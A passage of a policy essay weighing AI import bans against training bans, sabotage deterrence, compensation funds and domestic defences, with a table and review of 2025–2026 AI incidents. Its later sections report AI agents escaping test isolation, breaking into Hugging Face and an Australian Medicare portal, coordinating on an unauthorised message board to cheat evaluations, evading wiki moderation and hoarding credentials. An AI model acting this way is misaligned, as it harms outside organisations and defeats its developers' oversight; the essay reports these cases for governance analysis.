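The American order and the Chinese draft each miss what the other covers. The American order cut off Fable 5, an online service, which the Chinese draft would not cover. The draft applies when a company wants to share its model's weights, which Anthropic never did. Neither limits what a company may train or use internally, so neither would have protected the hospitals in the earlier example. Chip controls might have, but only if the developer was in a country that couldn't get the chips.

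### An agreement to stop the training itself

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose prohibiting dangerous training in every country, including those that make the chips. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

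Their draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level in the Chinese draft. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

The coalition would enforce the limits by finding the world's existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and putting any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored owner would struggle to break the ban today.

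But if algorithmic efficiency kept improving at its recent rate, in five years those 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10^24 model in about a week. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea but think the agreement would fail without it. They expect monitoring to be feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

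A very capable government could earn the IAIO's certificate and still run a secret project that its regulator would never report. Under the agreement, inspectors would look at the chips, so the United States and China wouldn't have to trust each other's regulators. But each would have to let inspectors into its data centres and risk exposing sensitive information.

Import bans hardly matter in this design. The coalition would begin by refusing to export chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose economic sanctions and then take other steps to disrupt the project.

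The obvious objection is that governments would give up the benefits of more capable AI for perhaps decades, and restrict scientists, because of a danger that experts still disagree about. A government that believed good regulators could manage the danger would much prefer the IAIO. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, a government could be certified for effectively enforcing standards that don't work. They add that no other industry is allowed to run a 10% risk of human extinction, which is roughly what many experts estimate for AI.

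The first part of this reply is persuasive for superintelligence but weaker for the models that the IAIO would license first. A regulator can require a developer to secure its model weights and test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons without solving the whole problem of human values. The second part depends on the 10% figure, which summarises opinions and isn't a measured accident rate. The figure doesn't have to be exact, though, because even at 1%, few governments would license a power station with a comparable risk.

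A secret project could also defeat the agreement, and would do the most damage if everyone else had stopped. The draft relies on frontier training being hard to hide, since it takes thousands of expensive chips. Scher and colleagues concede that they can't predict how well enforcement would work, and that a cheaper way of building AI could undo it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, a rival could spy on the project and then sabotage it. The rival might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and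 finally bomb the building. A state that expected this would have little to gain from racing ahead.

Unlike exclusion, the threat of sabotage works by reducing A, the strategic advantage in the compliance condition, because a wrecked model gives no advantage. In the earlier case, a government with a large strategic advantage refused to comply because it would have lost 9 units from exclusion but 10 from complying, 8 of which were the advantage. If it expected sabotage to destroy that advantage half the time, the advantage would be worth only 4 units. It would then lose 6 units by complying, less than the 9 from exclusion, so it would comply.

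Nuclear deterrence depends on each side recognising an attack, and a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. A dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one, and a laboratory could make its decisive advance by changing the software in a data centre it already uses. A rival that waited for proof might act too late, but if it acted on suspicion, it might bomb a commercial project and start a war.

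Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several ways to reduce this danger. States would explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals didn't have to guess. They can also argue that a threat needn't be certain to work, since a government may not want to risk billions of dollars on a project that its rivals would probably notice. This argument is plausible while frontier training needs enormous buildings with their own power supplies, but less so as training gets more efficient, because spies would have more places to search and saboteurs would have no obvious target.

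Even a credible threat of sabotage would leave some risks that cross borders without trade. A careless company can lose control of a model even if its government isn't seeking dominance, and a rival might not risk a war over another country's poor laboratory security. Sabotage is also poorly suited to stopping a terrorist group that runs a stolen model on a few dozen chips. Against such groups, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on tracking chips and guarding model weights.

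## How exclusion could raise the risk, and what could replace it

The calculations so far have assumed that an import ban doesn't make foreign developers more dangerous than they were before. Let b be the proportion by which S, the harm that arrives without trade, grows because of how excluded companies and governments react. Leaving out chip controls, the formula becomes:

harm avoided = eT + (r − b)S

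If foreign regulation doesn't improve, the ban does more harm than good in the catastrophic-AI case once b passes about 5%. In the aviation-like case, S would have to grow to about eighteen times its original size for the ban to do more harm than good. A regulator banning AI therefore can't ignore such reactions the way a regulator banning an airline mostly can.

### How excluded developers might react

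A regulator may learn less about a developer after banning it. A company shut out of the EU market would no longer have to report serious incidents to the European Commission. European researchers could still test any model the company published, but they might never hear about an accident during training or a model it kept for its own use.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting models and chips without offering a supervised alternative reduces visibility, because activity moves to smuggled chips, offshore providers and private computers. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools their organisation prohibited. The survey concerns employees breaking workplace rules, so it is only an analogy for developers in an excluded country. Exclusion also need not end contact.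 The FAA keeps a Category 2 country's existing airlines under heightened surveillance, and the IAIO could keep inspecting uncertified states that let its staff in.

Excluded developers might also give their models away. A company that can't sell subscriptions in Europe loses no European revenue by letting Europeans download its model's weights, and it gains users. It also loses control over how those users change or use the model. Gomes reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that training a model on a few dozen examples can remove its safeguards within minutes. Researchers have done the same to a closed OpenAI model through the company's customisation service, for less than $0.20, but OpenAI can cut off a customer who does this.

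Gomes's main example of an open-weight model from a company under restrictions is DeepSeek-R1, but those restrictions were American chip controls. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any government banned its products, so the bans can't have prompted the release. Chinese companies have continued to publish weights while most of the American market remained open to them. So an import ban would probably strengthen this practice, unless China's draft limits on exporting weights stopped it.

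Excluded countries could also build a market of their own, which would have plenty of potential customers. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, reports that 118 countries belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Standards in the second market wouldn't have to be lower, but the certified states would have little say over them.

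Sales to other customers would also weaken the incentive to comply. In the earlier example of a reliable ban, a government complied because exclusion would have cost it 9 units and compliance only 3. If sales elsewhere replaced 70% of what its companies lost, exclusion would cost it 2.7 units, less than compliance, and it would no longer comply.

Finally, a company that loses foreign revenue has to cut spending or find money elsewhere. It might dismiss safety researchers before the engineers who make its models more capable. Its government might make up the loss and expect military work in return. But a poorer company can afford fewer chips, which would make a dangerous training run less likely. There is little direct evidence about how AI companies would respond, so for AI this mechanism is mostly conjecture.

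### The shadow fleet

Trager and colleagues used shipping as one of their models because ports can turn away ships that don't meet safety standards. Since 2022, Western governments have also turned away many tankers for carrying Russian oil, and most of those tankers are still sailing.

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia capped the price of Russian oil at $60 a barrel. Russia turned to the shadow fleet, ships that sail outside the official system, often with obscure owners and without mainstream insurance. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* puts the earlier fleet at about 200 ships. By August 2025 the broker BRS counted 1,140 shadow oil tankers, more than 18% of the world's tanker fleet. The broker Clarksons counted around 1,500 tankers in the global sanctions fleet in 2026, but brokers define the fleet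 differently, so the two figures don't show how fast it grew. By 23 July 2026 the EU had barred more than 670 vessels from its ports and maritime services, according to PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026).

The barred ships still pass the coasts of the countries that barred them, particularly in the Baltic and the English Channel. On Christmas Day 2024 the shadow tanker *Eagle S* struck four data cables and a power cable in the Gulf of Finland. Rules about which ships may enter Finnish ports would not have protected the cables. The power cable's operators expected repairs to cost about €60 million.

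Governments also know less about these ships, which often conceal their movements. Several European countries now ask passing tankers for proof of insurance, and by January 2026 Britain had asked more than 600. But a certificate may not prove that a ship is covered. *Your Papers, Please* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes "phantom insurance" that provides no real cover, and Türkiye has told other governments that it struggled to verify policies after an incident (IOPC Funds, *Risk of Uninsured and Unsafe Ships*, 2025).

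Most mainstream insurers are Western and have to obey Western sanctions, so Russian companies have taken over much of the business. About a third of tankers crossing the Baltic are now insured by sanctioned companies that are Russian or linked to Russia, according to Lloyd's List figures in The Insider's *Авария танкера Caroline Bezengi вошла в число крупнейших экологических инцидентов*.

The Russian state also registers and protects some of these ships. Under pressure from Western governments, several other countries had removed ships from their registers. Some of those ships then sailed under false flags, which gave foreign warships a legal basis for boarding them. From the beginning of 2025 to June 2026, 107 vessels joined the Russian register, 87% of them already under sanctions, according to Babel's *Study: Russia transferred 107 shadow fleet vessels to its flag*. Russia offers them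 state-sponsored insurance and sometimes a naval escort. The number of ships using false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026, so the pressure had some effect, but tankers with a Russian naval escort are much riskier to board.

Even when a ship's flag is genuine, the government behind it may not take responsibility for the ship. In March 2026, an explosion left the Russian gas tanker *Arctic Metagaz* drifting in the Mediterranean for more than a month with almost 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas. Russia mounted no rescue, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the ship.

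It is harder to show that exclusion made the ships themselves less safe. Danish pilots have noticed a decline in crew quality. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Sanctioned shadow fleet oil tankers threaten environmental disaster, FT reports*, Anil Sharma, who runs the ship recycler GMS, thinks at least a third of the fleet and perhaps more than half should be scrapped. GMS would like to buy those ships, so he isn't a neutral judge. Exclusion is also retiring some old vessels. Sanctioned ships made up 58% of tanker scrapping deals in the first part of 2026, The Insider reported in August, but that was only 22 tankers, about 1.5% of Clarksons' total.

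### The wreck off Oman

The *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001, was carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India when an explosion disabled it off southern Yemen on 8 June 2026. It drifted without help until 30 June, when it ran aground on an island in a protected area off Oman, according to The Maritime Executive's *Spill From Grounded Tanker Begins to Reach Oman's Shores*. The EU, Britain and the United States had all sanctioned the ship over its Russian cargoes, not because inspectors had found it unsafe.

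Salvors would normally need authority from the owner or manager, but the company listed in Shanghai didn't respond. The ship's Cameroonian flag also appeared to be false, according to The Maritime Executive's *Oman Faces Environmental Catastrophe off Dhofar Coast From Grounded Tanker* (2026). The Omani government put the slick at about 390 square kilometres on 10 August, according to gCaptain's *Oman Says Massive Oil Spill from Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). Four days later, Tabrizy, Cartier and Saul mentioned estimates of 2,000 square kilometres in *Two Slicks Appear in Gulf as Huge Oil Spill off Oman* (2026).

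At first nobody seemed likely to pay for the response. The insurer on record was an unknown firm that claimed to have offices in Kyrgyzstan. The money turned out to come from AlfaStrakhovanie, a large Russian insurer, according to Lloyd's List reporting in Sellers (2026), *A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage*. The EU and Britain had sanctioned AlfaStrakhovanie too, so the salvors needed a waiver to accept its money. The leaks seem to have stopped by 26 October, according to The Maritime Executive's *Caroline Bezengi Oil Leaks Off Oman Have Been Halted*.

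The explosion probably came from a limpet mine, which would have crippled even a well-maintained, well-insured tanker. The sanctions mattered more afterwards, when the owner couldn't be found and the available money was illegal to use. The monsoon also delayed the salvage. The EU, Britain and the United States had imposed the sanctions, but the oil reached Oman.

In November the European Commission proposed banning all tankers insured in Russia. The ban might lead some owners to leave the trade, or to decide that real insurance isn't worth buying.

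Certified states could avoid part of this problem with AI by writing an exemption for emergency work into any ban. If a model escaped from an excluded developer, they would want to speak to the developer's engineers without waiting for a legal waiver.

The shadow fleet is good evidence that excluded operators can find other customers and a government to protect them, but weaker evidence against certification. A tanker owner couldn't get off the sanctions list by repairing the ship, so q in the compliance condition, the chance that exclusion would continue even if the owner complied, was high. The IAIO, by contrast, would readmit any state that met its standards. A ban on Chinese AI because it is Chinese, or a certificate that China believed it could never get, would be much more like the oil sanctions. The comparison also provides no evidence about free release, because tankers can't be copied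 and shared online as AI models can.

### A threat that nobody has to carry out

Supporters of exclusion can reply that these reactions come after a ban is imposed, and that an effective threat makes the ban unnecessary, as it did under the Montreal Protocol.

This is a strong reply if the threat is likely to succeed. Suppose a successful threat in the catastrophic-AI case removes 20% of S, or 19 units of harm. If the threat fails, the certified states impose the ban and S rises by 10%. They gain 4.5 units of protection but suffer 9.5 units of extra harm, a net loss of 5 units. On these invented figures, the threat is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of success.

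Governments may react to the threat of exclusion before anyone imposes a ban. A country that fears losing access to foreign AI or customers has a reason to build its own chips and find other buyers. Stauffacher describes governments already spending large sums on national computing and domestic models, though they have many motives for this.

Outsiders also have to believe the threat. In March 2026, with war in Iran driving up oil prices, the US Treasury temporarily let countries buy Russian oil that was stranded at sea, and it has since renewed that permission twice. A government that expected similar relief whenever AI became expensive would have less to fear from exclusion. If a threat failed, the certified states could quietly drop it to avoid the adverse reactions, but they would then find it hard to make outsiders believe the next one.

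### Offering access

Governments could offer benefits to states that agree to regulate, instead of penalising those that refuse. Stauffacher proposes binding rules for a few extreme risks, namely loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. In return, countries would get shared regional computing centres, open models partly funded by development banks, and help adapting open models. Each state would decide everything else for itself.

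The alternative would follow the example of banking regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system and left most other banking rules to individual countries. Stauffacher considers banking regulation a closer match for AI than aviation regulation. The binding rules would apply to AI models above a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 training operations that also showed capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems.

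The paper doesn't discuss import bans, but it is easy to see how access would change the compliance condition. If B is the value of the access that a government gets by complying, it complies when:

(p − q)M + B > C + A

In the earlier case where a ban would probably continue anyway, compliance cost 3 units and avoided a loss of 2, so an offer worth slightly more than 1 unit would have been enough to make complying worthwhile.

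Countries have to believe the promise, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty isn't an encouraging precedent. It offered peaceful technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and Stauffacher notes that many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers delivered less than they promised, so an AI offer would need money early on.

Access does least to prevent loss of control. The countries that most want foreign models and computing power can't train frontier models themselves, so they are also the least likely to lose control of one. The United States and China already have both, which makes B small for them, while A may be enormous. A wide agreement could still put diplomatic pressure on them, and Stauffacher expects rivals to accept the rules more readily if they apply equally to American, Chinese and European models. The threshold might also miss a lot, since no Chinese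 model is known to have reached it.

Sharing AI can also increase the risk of misuse. If a government broke its promises, the others could shut it out of a regional computing centre, but they couldn't take back an open model. An offer to share AI would be safer if it focused on computing power and models that were already public.

### Defences at home

A country can also reduce S without having to persuade a foreign government. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. It spread between computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about two months earlier, so installing the update would have stopped it from spreading that way. The attackers took their method from a leaked American intelligence tool, and they reached the hospitals without selling them anything.

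Better defences work whether an attack comes from a criminal, a thief with stolen weights or a foreign intelligence service. If they prevented 10% of the harm that arrives without trade in the catastrophic-AI case, that would be 9.5 units, more than twice what the import ban prevents by itself. They would also help against dangers unrelated to AI, which makes the spending easier to justify if no AI catastrophe happens.

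Defending hospitals includes protecting the services they depend on. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the war. Backup systems in another region would have helped those countries, regardless of their opinion of the data centres' owners.

For disease, the preparations include early detection, stocks of protective equipment and the ability to make vaccines quickly. These help even against a pathogen nobody has seen before, but they take time to work. Britain authorised the first fully tested covid vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. A pathogen designed to spread quickly could kill a great many people in that time. Poorer countries would also struggle to pay for these defences, and an outbreak they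 couldn't contain would reach everyone else.

Domestic defence is least reliable against a model that has escaped its developer. A hospital can fix the weaknesses its staff know about, but a very capable model might find new ones faster than the staff could fix them. Even if a country stopped every attack, its government couldn't switch off copies running on servers abroad, and those copies could keep attacking. Good defences might still give the developer and other governments time to shut the copies down.

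### Compensating the victims

The oil industry already pays for some harm that crosses borders. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which governments manage, have dealt with more than 150 incidents over more than 45 years and can provide up to $1 billion, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The money comes from companies that receive oil, so victims can be paid even if a shipowner disappears.

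A fund like this for AI could charge AI companies and large customers in member countries and use the money to compensate a hospital, even if the model that attacked it came from a country that refused to join. But the developer in that country would pay nothing, so the fund would give it no added reason to be careful.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers pooled funds like this alongside strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if the victim can't prove it was careless. Strict liability would help because an outsider may find it almost impossible to show what went wrong inside a model, and several companies may have contributed to the failure. It could also make developers safer if a court could reach their assets. But courts in different countries may disagree about whose law applies, and Tran warns that governments competing in AI will be reluctant to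 accept a common system.

The IOPC Funds would probably pay for a spill from an uninsured shadow tanker unless hostilities had caused it, a senior official said in Insurance Day's *Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill*. They refused to pay for the wreck of the *Caroline Bezengi* off Oman because they considered the explosion an act of war. An AI fund with the same exception could refuse to pay after a foreign government's cyberattack. If investigators couldn't tell whether a model had escaped or somebody had sent it, the hospital might wait years to learn whether the fund would pay.

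Compensation is also a poor remedy for the largest harms, partly because it can't help people who have died. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, nearly 14,000 times the maximum the oil funds offer. If a developer lost control of an AI and it did that much damage, the claims could bankrupt both the developer and the fund.

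## What the incidents so far show about how harm arrives

How much an import ban can achieve on its own depends on the size of S, the harm that reaches a country regardless of what it imports. The hospital example was invented, but since 2025 AI systems have broken into real organisations, some of them abroad, and people have used AI against victims in other countries. For each incident, we can ask whether an import ban in the victim's country would have stopped it.

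The answers below assume that the victim's country had already banned all AI from the developer's country, that it enforced the ban perfectly, and that the ban hadn't changed how the developer behaved. They therefore concern only the ban's protective effect. In the last row, which isn't about AI, the ban is on North Korean goods.

| Incident | Developer's country | Victim and country | Was the victim a customer? | Effect of a ban |
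|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal, June 2026 | United States | Services Australia, Australia | Not of this agent, which was internal | None |
| OpenAI agents on a wiki, by June 2026 | United States | A German-language wiki, country unclear | No sign of it | None |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | United States | Hugging Face, United States | Not of the main model, which was internal | None |
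| Four incidents in Anthropic's tests, disclosed 2026 | United States | Three organisations, plus those in the fourth incident, countries unclear | Unclear | None |
| Google's Gemini in a test, May 2026 | United States | Three companies, countries unclear | Unclear | None |
| Meta's disclosure, 2026 | United States | Unclear | Unclear | Probably none |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | United States (attackers in China) | About 30 targets in several countries | Unclear | None |
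| Scams with ChatGPT, 2025 | United States (scammers in Asia and Africa) | People in many countries | Some probably were | None, or slightly harmful |
| Shooting at Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | United States | Residents, Canada | The attacker had used ChatGPT | Might have removed the chatbot's influence |
| Bybit theft, February 2025 | North Korea (hackers) | A cryptocurrency exchange, Dubai | No | None |

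### A government website in Australia

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that it could be the first AI agent known to have hacked a government website.

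Australia had never bought this agent or admitted it to its market. The agent reached the portal over the internet, as any researcher looking for statistics would. The Australian government does use OpenAI's technology elsewhere. For example, the Department of Veterans' Affairs has tried a search tool built on an OpenAI model, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*. A ban on American AI would have blocked that tool and left the Medicare portal just as exposed.

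Governments could exclude connections as well as products. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, might have stopped this agent by blocking traffic from OpenAI's computers or from everywhere outside Australia, though a block on all foreign traffic would also have shut out foreign researchers. Blocking traffic would be less dependable against agents that had already taken over somebody else's computer, because their traffic would come from there. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they took control of an application run by a customer of another American cloud company.

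The damage in Australia was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint describes access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If this refers to the Medicare portal, the complaint goes further than the Australian government's account.

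Australian officials didn't notice the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

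Most known incidents are therefore ones that developers looked for and reported, and the number has kept growing. In September, Australian ministers thought that visits by OpenAI's agents to three other government sites had been entirely normal. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

### Accidents in American laboratories

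The attack on Hugging Face went much further. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, whose site people all over the world use to share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat in the tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

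The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The investigators attribute roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents were also running inside OpenAI. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both American companies, so an import ban wouldn't have applied. If Hugging Face had been French, a French ban on American AI would have made no difference, because the agents didn't need a customer in France.

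The attack could still have led to harm through trade. The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, although the company found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. If they had tampered with a popular model, everyone who downloaded it from abroad would have imported the altered version. A ban on uncertified AI would probably not have blocked the file if its original developer was in a certified country.

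OpenAI's agents also took over pages on DseWiki, a German-language wiki. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. Outside researchers concluded from this that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI disclosed nothing until Reuters reported the story.

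After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations because a mistake had given the models access to the open internet. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in sessions the first review had missed (CNA, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*). Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). The three incidents in the first review amount to about one in 47,000 sessions. A company could miss incidents this rare, but it should still expect a few if it runs hundreds of thousands of such sessions.

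Less is known about the other companies. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian regional site bzh.life. Meta has also said that its AI hacked into places it shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). British government researchers disclosed that models had tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). A country that banned a foreign model would probably still want its own researchers to test it, and a badly isolated test could let the model out inside that country.

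By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

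How many of these cases count as loss of control depends on whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents promptly. Hugging Face is a borderline case because OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem but could still turn the agents off. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the test runs the same day.

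All four companies have their headquarters in California. The IAIO might well have certified the United States, even though the sample standards require licences for frontier training and the companies' safety agreement with the White House isn't binding. A certification scheme would have much less to offer without the country that has the most advanced developers, so its founders would have tried hard to include it. If it had been certified, other members would have had no reason to ban American AI, and certification could have helped Australia only by making OpenAI's tests safer.

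Regulation at the source doesn't guarantee protection. California's law on the internal use of frontier models was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law may have had little bearing on the accidents, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state is suing under consumer protection and public nuisance law.

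### Attackers who use American models

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers manipulated Claude into carrying out 80–90% of the work against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic didn't name the victims and published few technical details, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

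Anthropic didn't offer Claude in China, and in September 2025, the month it detected the campaign, it also barred companies elsewhere whose majority owners were in China. The attackers got access anyway and lost it when Anthropic found and closed their accounts.

A ban in a victim's country would have had even less effect. If a Belgian bank had forbidden its employees to use Claude, the group could have attacked it just as easily. Only Anthropic could see what the attackers were asking its model to do. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, they would have had no accounts for anyone to close.

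Ordinary criminals have also used American models from abroad. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes an OpenAI report on scam groups in three countries, including Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent investment personas. OpenAI also found that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as criminals used them to create scams. The comparison makes OpenAI's product look good, but it points to a drawback of a ban. A country that excluded ChatGPT would still receive the fraudulent messages, and its residents would have one fewer tool for checking them.

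### A harm that came with the product

An import ban might have made a difference in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the site of a mass shooting in February 2026. Plaintiffs have filed more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the shooting, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and says it has strengthened the chatbot's safeguards.

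If the lawsuits are right, a Canadian ban on American AI could have removed ChatGPT's contribution to the attack, unless the attacker had used a VPN or found another chatbot. Eight American states have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Harm like this reaches people because somebody in their country uses the product, so it belongs in T.

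These lawsuits are a reason not to estimate S by counting rows in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records for agents that had acted without permission, so they mostly found harm that doesn't require a customer. Nobody has searched as thoroughly for the harm that chatbots do to foreign users, and there could be a lot of it. The incidents establish that AI harm can arrive without trade, but a government can't tell from them whether such harm is 5% or 95% of the AI harm it faces.

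The table also leaves out developers that don't search for incidents or don't report what they find. It lists no accidents in Chinese laboratories. Chinese developers may have had none, perhaps because their models are less capable, or they may have had some that outsiders haven't heard about.

### North Korea

North Korea trades less with the rest of the world than almost any other country. In 2017 the United Nations Security Council banned most of its main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and most of its remaining trade is with China. But the FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, on 21 February 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the country's total thefts in 2025 at about $2 billion. The American and British governments also blame North Korea for WannaCry, the ransomware that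 disrupted English hospitals in 2017.

The hackers didn't need Bybit to buy anything from North Korea. Exclusion helped somewhat afterwards, because exchanges that recognised the stolen money could freeze it. But two months later, Bybit's chief executive said they had frozen less than 4% of it.

Sanctions may even have given North Korea more reason to steal. A government that can't earn foreign currency by selling coal has to find it elsewhere, and a UN panel reported in 2024 that cyberattacks were thought to bring in about half of the country's foreign currency. But the 2017 sanctions can't be the whole explanation, because North Korean hackers were already robbing banks before then. In 2016 they took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

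North Koreans also get remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of them had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American companies, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in North Korea. This is closer to trade, because the companies are buying the workers' labour, and careful identity checks can stop it. American sanctions already prohibited hiring these workers, but enforcement was weak.

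North Korea is a better comparison for AI misuse than for AI accidents. A hacker needs skill and a fairly ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. Such an isolated state would struggle to build a model capable of escaping, but it could use one that someone else had built or published.

### How likely a catastrophe is

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. OpenAI considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe it has found so far, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), and the agents obtained only limited private data there. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how harm can arrive but poor evidence of how much harm could follow.

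The agents' motives are mildly reassuring. The investigators found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Agents that want a better score have no obvious reason to disable a hospital. But some of them recognised that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised and did it anyway. OpenAI also found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group, which could be useful for almost any goal.

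Nearly all the investigation's evidence came from 7–13 July, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded from its scope the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February, before most of these incidents became known. It concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of escaping human control in a lasting way but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The summer's events show that agents can get past a developer's barriers and cooperate for days. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on a model running at OpenAI,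 so OpenAI could stop it, whereas in the hospital example copies of the model had spread over the internet.

The evidence on biological misuse is also indirect. According to the same report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Their uncertainty doesn't show that a novice could do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial from summer 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Newer models might help more than those tested.

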